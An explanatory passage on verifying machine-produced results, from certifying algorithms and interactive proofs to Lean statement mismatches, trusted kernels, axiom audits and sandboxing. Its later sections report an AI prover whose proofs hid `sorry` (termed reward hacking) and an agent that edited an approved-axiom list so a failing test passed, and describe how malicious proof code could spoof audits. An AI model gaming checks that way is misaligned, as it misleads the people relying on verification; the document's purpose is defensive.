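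Each new round with fresh coin flips halves the risk again. A wrong product survives ten rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, and twenty rounds with a probability of less than one in a million. These figures give the chance that a wrong answer passes. To work out the chance that an answer that passed is wrong, the tester also needs an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right before the test. Someone who starts at even odds has odds of at least 128 to 1 that the answer is right after seven successful rounds, or about 99.2 percent, which is high enough for the payment system.

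Spot checks are much weaker. If one of the million entries in Z is wrong, recomputing 100 entries chosen at random will find it only one time in 10,000. Freivalds's test catches it half the time in a single round because every entry can affect the result. But the coins must stay secret until the program has given its final answer, because a program given r in advance could produce a false Z that passes.

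### A certificate that a puzzle has no solution

Proving that a puzzle has no solution does not always take a certificate as long as the one for the Pythagorean triples.

Suppose everyone on an island either always tells the truth or always lies. A thousand islanders make several thousand statements, all of the form "that person is a liar". If Ana calls Ben a liar, then exactly one of them is a liar. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to divide the islanders into truth-tellers and liars, and a program reports that none of them is consistent with all the statements.

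Suppose the program adds five names: Ana calls Ben a liar, Ben calls Cleo a liar, Cleo calls Dan a liar, Dan calls Eva a liar, and Eva calls Ana a liar. If Ana tells the truth, Ben lies, Cleo tells the truth, Dan lies and Eva tells the truth, which makes Ana a liar, a contradiction. Assuming Ana lies leads to the opposite contradiction. These five statements rule out all 2<sup>1000</sup> possibilities, and any ring with an odd number of accusations would too. The reader only has to confirm that the five statements are in the puzzle.

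*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) begins with the same problem, stated as coloring a network with two colors. It also shows how to find the ring. The program assumes that one islander tells the truth, works outward through the accusations, and records which person led to each conclusion. If it finds an accusation between two people it has marked as the same type, it traces both back to the start. The two trails are either both even or both odd in length, so their combined length is even, and the accusation joining them makes the total odd.

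Programs that work like this are called certifying algorithms. For each input they give an answer and a witness, or certificate, and a simple checker confirms that the witness proves the answer. The idea became a design principle after a bug in LEDA, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher's software library. LEDA had included a program since 1991 to decide whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was correct, but its code had a bug that took several days to find.

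They changed the program so that, whenever it answers no, it also points to one of two forbidden patterns inside the network. One is five points that are all connected to each other, and the other is three houses that are each connected to the same three utilities. A user can confirm that the pattern is there and follow a short proof that it can't be drawn without crossings. The user doesn't need the much harder theorem that every network that can't be drawn without crossings contains one of these patterns.

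Certificates can also show that no better answer exists. A program that gives 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 can add the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. Both numbers are divisible by 18. Any other common divisor also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger.

A certificate can depend on an assumption that nobody has checked. Suppose a program reports that a customer list contains no Morgan, and offers as evidence that Moore and Morris are next to each other. This proves the claim if the list is in alphabetical order, but confirming the order means reading the whole list. McConnell and colleagues allow certificates like this, which prove only that either the answer is right or the input didn't meet the program's requirements.

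McConnell and colleagues argue that only certifying programs are satisfactory for complex tasks. Their case is strong for individual answers, because if the certificate is correct, it doesn't matter how complicated or unreliable the program is. Mehlhorn points out, in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, that a developer can keep the program secret and publish only the checker. Some problems, however, have no convenient certificate. In 2010, fast programs could decide whether a network stays connected after losing any two points, but every known certifying version was slower.

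### Testing a program by questioning it

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes checkers for programs that give no certificates. These checkers run the program on other inputs related to the original and test whether the answers are consistent.

One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose it reports that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names in a copy of it, and asks the program whether the copy is the same as G. If the program is always right, it will answer yes when the coin chose G and no when it chose H. But if G and H are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin, so the program has only a one-in-two chance of giving the expected answer. Twenty rounds reduce the chance of missing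 the error to less than one in a million. If the program instead reports that G and H are the same, the checker can use further questions to work out which names match and then confirm the match directly.

These checks guarantee one answer, not the program as a whole. A program that is right about G and H but wrong about other networks may pass or fail the check. McConnell and colleagues object that the checkers can be complicated programs too, which people then have to trust.

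Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld later used random questions to correct mistakes as well as detect them. Suppose a program adds correctly for most pairs of numbers, but perhaps not for 57 and 68. The user picks a random number, say 1,000, and asks for 57 + 1,000, then 68 − 1,000, then the sum of the two answers. The result should still be 125, and the program never has to add 57 and 68 directly. Getting the same answer from a language model to several wordings of a question is much weaker evidence, because the model can make the same mistake however people phrase the question.

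Blum and Kannan assumed that the program's answer to a question doesn't depend on what the checker asked before, but an AI system that remembers the conversation might adapt its answers. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, allow for such adaptation. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may be far more powerful and may be trying to deceive it. The game with the shuffled networks still works, because even a prover with unlimited computing power can't work out the result of a secret coin toss from a question that contains no information about it.

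In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, showed that a weak verifier can use an interactive proof to check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomical amount of time. This includes claims that a puzzle has no solution, even when nobody knows a short certificate for them. But the prover may still have to do an enormous amount of work, and the claim has to be mathematically exact. Researchers have proposed debate between AI systems as a way to extend the idea to arguments in ordinary language.

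The confidence that an interactive proof provides can also be hard to pass on. Anyone can check Weis's factors by multiplying them again, but a record of the network game proves little to an outsider, because the two sides could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand.

### What to ask for

Someone who has set a bar should usually ask for the highest item on this list that the claim allows:

1. A short certificate with a simple way to check it, such as the factors of RSA-896.
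2. A random test or interactive proof with a known limit on its error. The person relying on it should choose the random numbers or trust whoever did.
3. A formal proof, or a long certificate such as the one for the Pythagorean triples, that a program can check. The formal statement should be short enough to read.
4. A proof in ordinary language that specialists have read in full. In October 2026 OpenAI released an eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, possible exceptions to an expected pattern in number theory, do not exist. Mathematicians soon shortened it to five pages, which an expert can check in a few hours, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).
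5. The same result from people who wrote their own software.
6. A good record on similar problems whose answers people could check.
7. A bare assertion.

The order is only a guide. A five-page argument that ten specialists have read may deserve more confidence than a formal proof whose definitions nobody has read.

A rumor from late November 2026 shows how little the last item can be worth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, citing several reliable sources, wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had important results about code-breaking. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), this grew into a rumor that AI had made factoring much easier. Aaronson's word was some evidence for what he wrote, but not for the rumor. Constantin (2026) reports in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*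 that cryptographers soon described Anthropic's result as theoretical and no threat to today's encryption. If a company had a fast factoring method, it could prove this without revealing the method by publishing the factors of a much larger challenge number.

Similar claims can call for different evidence. Two results concern how many colors are needed to color every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colors are not enough by giving 1,581 points that cannot be colored with four, and Jaan Parts later reduced the number of points to 509. OpenAI's new proof that five colors are not enough uses an entirely different argument, although Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected it to rely on a larger set of points. Anyone checking the proof therefore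 has to rely on the argument itself or on OpenAI's Lean version.

Many claims that something does not exist have no known short certificate. An odd ring is always enough for the island puzzle, but nobody knows a certificate that is short in every case for a puzzle with three colors instead of two types of people. Most researchers doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that none does. The length can also depend on the rules of proof. A person who is allowed to count can prove in one line that 101 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 100 holes. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that one common method, which does not allow counting, needs enormously long proofs of this fact and of the same fact for larger numbers.

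Claims about everything a program might do are hard to verify for a similar reason. An input that crashes a server is a short certificate that the server has a flaw, but an AI system's report that it searched for flaws and found none does not certify that none exist. A formal proof can sometimes rule out a whole class of flaws, but the proof is not guaranteed to be short.

A claim about the physical world, such as that a drug works, depends on observations that no calculation can replace. An AI system's claim that a summary is fair or that a legal argument is persuasive usually can't be stated exactly enough for a certificate to prove it.

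## Checking that the formal statement says what was claimed

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. Whether that statement means the same as the claim in the paper is a separate question. On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup> = z<sup>n</sup> if n is 3 or more. Slightly rewritten, his Lean version is:

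```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The sign ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, and it looks like the theorem. But it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Adding the conditions x > 0 and y > 0 fixes it.

This mistake would not fool anyone for long, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. Suppose an AI system wrote this instead:

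```
def TooEasy : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → ∃ n ≥ 3, x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The sign ∃ means "there is", so this version states only that the equation fails for at least one n from 3 up, whereas Fermat's theorem states that it fails for all of them. The weaker statement has a short proof. If x<sup>3</sup> + y<sup>3</sup> = z<sup>3</sup>, then z is larger than x and y, so z<sup>4</sup> = zx<sup>3</sup> + zy<sup>3</sup> is larger than x<sup>4</sup> + y<sup>4</sup>. The equation therefore fails for 3 or for 4. Lean would accept this proof, and a careless reader might think it settled a problem that took mathematicians more than 350 years.

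The opposite risk arises when an AI system reports a disproof, because the formal statement may be false even though the intended one is true. Anyone could disprove Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem by substituting zeros, but that would not disprove the theorem itself. This matters in practice because *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release as counterexamples.

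The mistake can also be in a definition. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to prove the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in Isabelle. The definition of "prime" was so strict that no number met it. The proof was valid, but only because any statement about all members of an empty collection is true.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote three small Lean files that show how little automatic checks help confirm that a formal statement says what was claimed. One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only member is zero, where 2 and 5 both name zero. Another proves it by redefining the plus sign. The third proves that 1 is prime by leaving out the condition that a prime must be at least 2. All three files passed every automatic check, including one by a separately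 written checker. A person can find the problem only by reading the statements and definitions.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

Anyone who knows Lean well can find the mistake in Buzzard's one-line Fermat. A statement is much harder to read when it uses ideas that Mathlib does not yet define. The Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry with a $1 million prize, is an extreme case. In November 2026 someone proposed a Lean version for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. According to Xena, the statement depended on more than 10,000 lines of new code, because Mathlib lacked several of the definitions it needed.

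Axiom's code states the classification of finite simple groups in five lines, but the file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the essential definitions. Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

His reasoning is sound for one kind of mistake. If the code described one of the 26 exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the theorem's list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a proof is little protection against an entry that is too broad. If the definition of one family accidentally covered groups that belong elsewhere, the theorem would only become easier to prove.

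The Hodge statement lacks even this support, because nobody has proved the conjecture. If an AI system produces a proof or a disproof of the Lean version, people will first have to rule out a mistake in the 10,000 lines.

### What Lean checked in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raised the same question for hundreds of results at once. Its 722 manuscripts concern 372 problems in 17 branches of mathematics. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more later. Published figures for how many results Lean has checked range from 162 to more than 300, mainly because they count different things.

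The lowest figure comes from the French outlet Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), which reported on 8 October that Lean had checked the main results of 162 manuscripts, or 22 percent. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, repeat the number and attribute it to OpenAI. Neither source explains the count. However, 162 is 44 percent of the 372 problems, close to the other published percentages, so somebody may have mistaken a count of problems for a count of papers.

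Two days later the same outlet gave a higher figure. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) puts the number of main results with a Lean version at 300 out of 719, or about 42 percent, after OpenAI updated the release on 7 October. The total is 719 because OpenAI had by then withdrawn three manuscripts. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own description of the release also gives roughly 42 percent.

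Buzzard's November figure of 45 percent is the share of all 722 papers that have any Lean code, even if the code proves only a minor step. That would be about 325 papers. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, perhaps fewer because one problem can have several papers. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 252. That number is the most useful to someone who wants to rely on a headline result, but it is only an upper limit on how many of the formal statements are right.

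One of the 38, paper 194, claims to prove the whole of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Xena reports that the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. A reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could wrongly conclude that the code proves the full conjecture.

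Leech and colleagues reported that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not checked this systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

The sign error that led to the three withdrawals was a different kind of fault. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed. OpenAI corrected 14 more manuscripts on the same day. Lean catches wrong signs in proofs, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. The episode is therefore an argument for formal proofs, and it supports OpenAI's own warning, quoted in Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could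 have issues."

It also shows how errors can spread within such a release. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Anyone who wants to use its result has to check those two as well.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked written proof

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean has checked only the formal proof, not the one in the paper. DeDeo and Duede illustrate the difference with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the whole numbers up to N, plus one. M is not divisible by any number from 2 to N. The faulty step is to conclude from this that M is prime. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. (The correct proof uses a prime factor of M, which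 has to be larger than N.) Lean has valid proofs of the theorem, but they don't show that this proof is valid.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a similar case. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen compared the company's paper with its Lean code. According to Actu Alt Plus, they found that one estimate requires m + 4 derivatives in the paper but m + 5 in the code, and that one bound has an extra term in the code. They also gave an AI system a deliberately wrong factorization to translate. The system corrected the mistake while translating, so Lean accepted the result without checking the original reasoning.

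Readers who only want to know whether the final theorem is true can still rely on the formal proof, provided that the final statement is right. But they can't rely on it if they want to use the paper's estimate in other work, because Lean checked a version that assumes more.

Someone also needs to compare the final statement with what people think the result is. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, note that OpenAI's theorem is about fluids driven by an outside force, while most people take "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without one. A perfect match between paper and code would not make the popular description correct. When they wrote in September, mathematicians were still reviewing OpenAI's paper, a review that included comparing its claim with the Lean statement.

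### How to compare the statement with the claim

The person checking should begin by copying the formal statement into a short file that imports only a vetted library, such as Mathlib, and adding any definitions the library lacks. They replace the proof with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. In a large project, the right statement can take some work to find. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that uses fixed rules to find a few candidates for each theorem in a paper and then has a language model compare them.

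The file should name the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, because code often stops working when these change. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, moving several collections of proofs to one common version eliminated 67 percent of the solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

A short file makes the statement easier to read, but readers can still misunderstand the library. Mathlib's definitions are reliable, though some of its conventions surprise newcomers. It counts zero as a natural number, sets 1/0 equal to 0, and also sets 2 − 5 equal to 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. A formula that looks familiar can therefore mean something unusual in edge cases.

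The next step is to make sure that the AI system proved this statement and not a similar one. Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, does this automatically. It confirms that the theorem and the definitions behind it are the same in the short file and the full solution, and then checks the proof. It would reject a solution that redefined the plus sign, for example. In a benchmark from the developers of Lean, people write each problem statement once, and a solution counts only if Comparator accepts it.

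Comparator assumes that the short file is correct. If an AI system wrote both files, a pass shows only that the system was consistent. OpenAI's Lean code has a directory of such short files, which contain `sorry` because they are challenges for rechecking the proofs, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. The file for paper 194 states the corollary, so a pass would confirm the corollary. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems that uses Comparator. Epoch had an AI system write 18 of the statements and warns that these may contain errors, because its staff are not Lean experts.

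Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every new definition it uses. *AIProver* (2026) includes a routine for this, written for an AI agent but equally useful to a person. The reader goes through the English theorem clause by clause and finds the part of the Lean statement that expresses each object, condition, quantifier ("for all" or "there is") and conclusion. They then check the Lean statement for anything that isn't in the English, such as an extra condition or a fixed value. People tend to skip this second pass, although it is the one that finds added conditions that make the theorem easier to prove.

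Software can shorten the reading. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) mentions a theorem about Brownian motion (a mathematical model of random movement) that depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool called Lean Compass selects 14 of them for a person to read. The reader has to trust that the tool did not leave out a faulty one. Readers also miss things, especially when a definition looks like one they know. Someone who knows Fermat's Last Theorem well, for example, may not check whether ℕ includes zero.

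Testing a definition on known cases can catch errors that readers miss. If the code defines "prime", it should be possible to prove that 2 and 3 are prime and that 1 and 4 are not. Trying to prove that 2 and 3 are prime would have exposed the error in the Isabelle definition, and the test on 1 would have exposed the one in Sonny's. A definition of one of the exceptional groups can be tested by checking the group's size, which is 7,920 elements for the smallest. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used this approach with AI auditors, which were told to look for subtle errors by checking special cases of the definitions and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorems.

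Testing special cases exposes false statements, such as Buzzard's, but not `TooEasy`, which is true in every case. To catch a statement like `TooEasy`, the checker should try to derive something the real theorem would imply, such as the fact that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes. This follows immediately from Fermat's theorem but not from `TooEasy`. Both kinds of test cover only what somebody thought to try. Sidharth Hariharan, a leader of a project to formalize results about sphere packing, told DeDeo and Duede that sometimes errors "don't get caught till you try something very bizarre or very deep."

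If a lot depends on the result, a second person should formalize the claim without seeing the first version. The two can then try to prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent. This works well against slips and personal misreadings, because two people rarely make the same mistake. But they may share an error if the English is ambiguous, both forget the zero case, or both use the same faulty library definition.

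An equivalence proof can also be valid but uninformative. In logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so once Fermat's theorem has a proof, Lean will accept a proof that it is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. An equivalence proof helps show that the formal statement matches the intended one only if it does not use the theorem itself. It is best to finish the equivalence proof before anyone looks at the AI system's proof.

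### Why somebody still has to understand the statement

These steps can make a mismatch very unlikely, but they cannot prove there is none. To prove in Lean that a formal statement matches an idea, someone would first have to write the idea in Lean. That would produce another formal statement, and its match to the idea would also need to be proved. DeDeo and Duede conclude that confidence in the match is inductive, meaning it grows with evidence, as in natural science, and never reaches the certainty of a deduction.

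DeMillo and Lipton raise this difficulty as part of a wider attack on machine-made proofs. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. Euler meant solids without holes or cavities, but he had no exact way to say so. The result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about another hundred years of counterexamples and argument to find the right definition. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to misread conjectures in similar ways and produce flawless proofs of the wrong statement.

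That could happen, but the example is less damaging to formal proofs than they suggest. Euler's difficulty came from his vague idea of a solid, which misled people who had no computers. Writing the formula in Lean forces the author to choose a definition, and anyone can then check whether a picture frame satisfies it. Most theorems in the OpenAI release also use concepts that mathematicians settled long ago, so there is usually a right definition to compare with.

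Expert reading therefore works well when the statement is short and its concepts are well established. OpenAI's 199-page paper on a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong example. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, the function at the center of the hypothesis. A specialist can read nine lines several times in an afternoon. Many people have already used the definition in other proofs, which would probably have exposed a serious mistake in it.

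New definitions written by AI have no such history. DeDeo and Duede note that when people translate a proof by hand, they usually follow it step by step, which gives them another reason to believe that the result matches the original. If an AI system does the translation, it's possible that nobody has followed the proof. For the exceptional groups, a group theorist may not be able to read the Lean definitions, and a Lean expert may not know the groups well enough to notice that a definition is wrong, so they would have to go through the 5,600 lines together.

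## What a proof assistant checks and what must still be trusted

A reader who has confirmed that the formal statement is right still needs to know that the proof establishes it. In a proof assistant, only the kernel checks this, and the rest of the software prepares the kernel's input. The theorem `swap`, which states that "p and q" implies "q and p", is a small enough example to follow from beginning to end.

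### From source text to verdict

People and AI systems often write proofs as lists of tactics, which are commands that build a proof step by step. With tactics, `swap` looks like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The `constructor` tactic splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p, and the next two lines prove them from h. When Lean runs these commands, they produce a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument:

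```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

Here `And.intro` is the rule that combines proofs of two statements into a proof of both.

The kernel receives only the proof term and the formal statement. It determines that the term proves "q and p", which matches the statement, and records `swap` as a theorem. If a bug in `constructor` had reversed the two halves, the kernel would have found that the term proved "p and q" and rejected it, so the tactics don't have to be correct.

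Some comparisons require a calculation. The proof of 1 + 1 = 2 can be just `rfl`, the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel calculates 1 + 1 and finds that both sides are 2.

### Stored proofs and protected theorems

Lean and Rocq keep the proof term in a file. Any program that implements the same rules can check it later, on another machine, without rerunning the tactics.

HOL Light and Isabelle use a different design, which comes from LCF, a system that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. In an LCF-style system, a theorem is a special kind of value that the programming language allows only the kernel's functions to create. To prove `swap`, a user calls a function that assumes "p and q", then two functions that extract q and p from it. Another function joins them into "q and p", and a last one turns the assumption into the "if" part of the theorem. Users can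 write any program they like to choose these calls.

An LCF-style system can discard each proof step after performing it, which saves a lot of memory. But unless the system was set up to record its steps, a second checker has no proof to check, and someone who doubts the result has to rerun the original program. Stored proofs are more convenient for AI results because the recipient can check them without running the code that produced them.

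### The trusted base

With either design, a few things have to work correctly for the kernel's verdict to be reliable.

| Part | What could go wrong | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | The proof assumes something false or unproved | A list of every axiom the proof uses |
| Logic | The rules themselves lead to a contradiction | Proofs that relate the rules to set theory |
| Kernel code | The program doesn't follow the rules | Other kernels, including some with their own correctness proofs |
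| Compiler | The machine code differs from the kernel's source code | Kernels in other programming languages |
| Hardware | A memory error changes the verdict | Repeating the check on another machine |

Lean's logic is probably the least worrying thing that must be trusted. Most mathematicians use ZFC set theory as their foundation, while Lean uses type theory. As Hales explains, Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate between ZFC and a close relative of Lean's type theory. Translating the type theory into set theory requires the extra assumption that certain extremely large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. If ZFC is extended with infinitely many of these, a contradiction in either system would imply a contradiction in the other.

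*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proved the stronger result that Lean's rules and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is one such statement. Any proof that the extended theory is free of contradictions has to assume something beyond the theory, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But set theorists have studied the extended theory's assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction.

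### Axioms and placeholders

Lean's three standard axioms are ordinary mathematical principles:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets an author treat related objects as the same, such as the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) when they stand for the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.
- `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any collection that has at least one, without identifying which. Together with the other two, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

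The placeholder `sorry` is more dangerous. Lean treats it as a further axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything:

```
theorem anything (p : Prop) : p := sorry
theorem bad : 2 + 2 = 5 := anything _
#print axioms bad
```

Lean gives a warning about the first theorem but shows the second with two blue check marks, its usual sign of a finished proof, because the second does follow from the first. In a large project the two might be in different files, so a reader of the second would not see the warning. The last line exposes the problem by making Lean list every axiom that `bad` relies on, directly or through other results, which here is `sorryAx`. For `swap`, Lean reports no axioms.

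Vamshi and Yang (2026) show in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* how much difference the `#print axioms` command can make. They tested AI systems on 659 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, using a search method that tried up to 128 proofs per problem. With this method, one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, produced proofs of 44 problems that compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`. They then added `#print axioms` to each proof and compiled it again. Nineteen of the 44 depended on `sorryAx`, which left 25.

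The gap came from `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem. If it doesn't finish the proof, it leaves a hidden `sorry`, which Lean sometimes failed to report. The same audit found no such proofs from two other models. Vamshi and Yang call the behavior reward hacking, which seems to conflict with Breitner's remark that he had seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unasked. But training may simply have reinforced the pattern without the model trying to deceive anyone.

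An unfamiliar axiom can also mean that a proof relies on Lean's compiler. The kernel is slow at long calculations, so Lean offers a shortcut called native evaluation, which compiles the calculation, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits used this shortcut. The firm found a text-slicing function whose compiled version disagreed with its definition. For a one-byte piece at an enormously distant position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel had no bug, and `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom that named native evaluation.

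A clean list doesn't rule out every kind of assumption. If an author writes the missing step into the theorem as a condition, Lean does not count it as an axiom:

```
theorem alsoBad (h : 2 + 2 = 5) : 2 + 2 = 5 := h
```

This theorem needs no axioms and is true but useless. *A fully Lean-verified quadratic lower bound on the border determinantal complexity* (2026) warns about a realistic version of the same problem, in which a theorem assumes the bound it was supposed to prove.

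The command also covers only what Lean has compiled. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, from Rocq to Lean. The first audit of the whole project found that its main file imported none of the translated files, so a build that seemed to cover everything had compiled only that file. The audit also found 1,091 propositions that the translation had reduced to `True`, which is trivial to prove.

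An AI agent that can edit the project may be able to edit the audit too. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), an automatic test compared each important theorem's axioms with an approved list. While repairing a failed test, one agent added `sorry` to the approved lists for two theorems to make it pass. Another audit noticed the change fourteen minutes later, before it reached the main version. This was the only recorded case in that project, but it is a good reason to keep the approved list where the agents can't change it.

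### Why proof code belongs in a sandbox

A Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs, and Lean runs some of them while it compiles the file. Authors use these programs to define new tactics and notation. But such a program can also delete files, copy passwords or interfere with Lean itself, for example by adding a theorem that the kernel has never checked. New notation could also make `#print axioms`, the command that lists the axioms a proof depends on, display a harmless list instead of the real one.

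The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious category as a precaution. This does not mean that most of them contain an attack.

The available tools offer different levels of protection. *AXLE* (2026) presents a cloud service that rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside the standard three. It is fast enough for large numbers of proofs, but it assumes that every theorem went through the kernel normally. lean4checker tests that assumption by running the stored proofs through the kernel again, but the Lean Language Reference warns that a skilled attacker could corrupt the stored files or take over the computer during the original build.

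Comparator deals with both risks. It compiles the untrusted code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach, and then exports the definitions and proof terms as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of the data and sends the proofs through the kernel, without running any code that the AI system wrote. According to the Comparator documentation, the user lists the permitted axioms in a separate file and can also turn on a second kernel. The sandbox becomes part of the trusted base, so it is still sensible to use a machine that holds no passwords or private files.

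Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a simpler command, `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. The command is easy enough to use that even a small proof has little reason to go unchecked.

### The cost of compiling Fermat's Last Theorem

A very large proof can be hard to compile even once. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents finished such a proof on 17 August 2026, after eleven days. People wrote the one-line goal, but none of the mathematics or the other Lean code. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that split the proof into tens of thousands of theorems and compiled each one separately, assuming the theorems its proof relied on.

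This let many agents work at once, but a "proved" mark on the last theorem did not guarantee that the whole proof was valid. The separate proofs might have depended on each other in a circle, for example. Twenty-five minutes after the last proof passed, a Claude agent recommended calling the theorem "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The next morning, Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later they built everything as a single project, with a test that fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. They also ran Comparator and nanoda, a separately written Lean kernel, and both accepted the proof.

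A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. If all the cores were busy throughout, the same work would take a single core more than three weeks. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard found the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it is only a little more than five times Mathlib's length. Part of the excess comes from repetition, since by Claude's account about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copied from elsewhere in the project. Around 11,700 files also set their own limits on how much computation Lean may do, in some cases 2,000 times the default.

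Compiling the project again in a few years will be even harder unless someone preserves the old software. When the team moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib, 26 percent of the proof files changed, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs.

Most people therefore have to rely on someone else's report that the code compiles. Buzzard compiled it on a machine that Anthropic lent him, so in principle the company must be trusted too. Anthropic has little apparent reason to tamper with a check of a theorem that mathematicians have accepted since the 1990s, but for a new result with a large prize, a checker should rent a machine from someone else.

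Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. He had an AI agent find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, which left him about 100 lines to read, all defining a harmless tactic. This check was a good use of a person's time, although it depended on the agent not missing anything.

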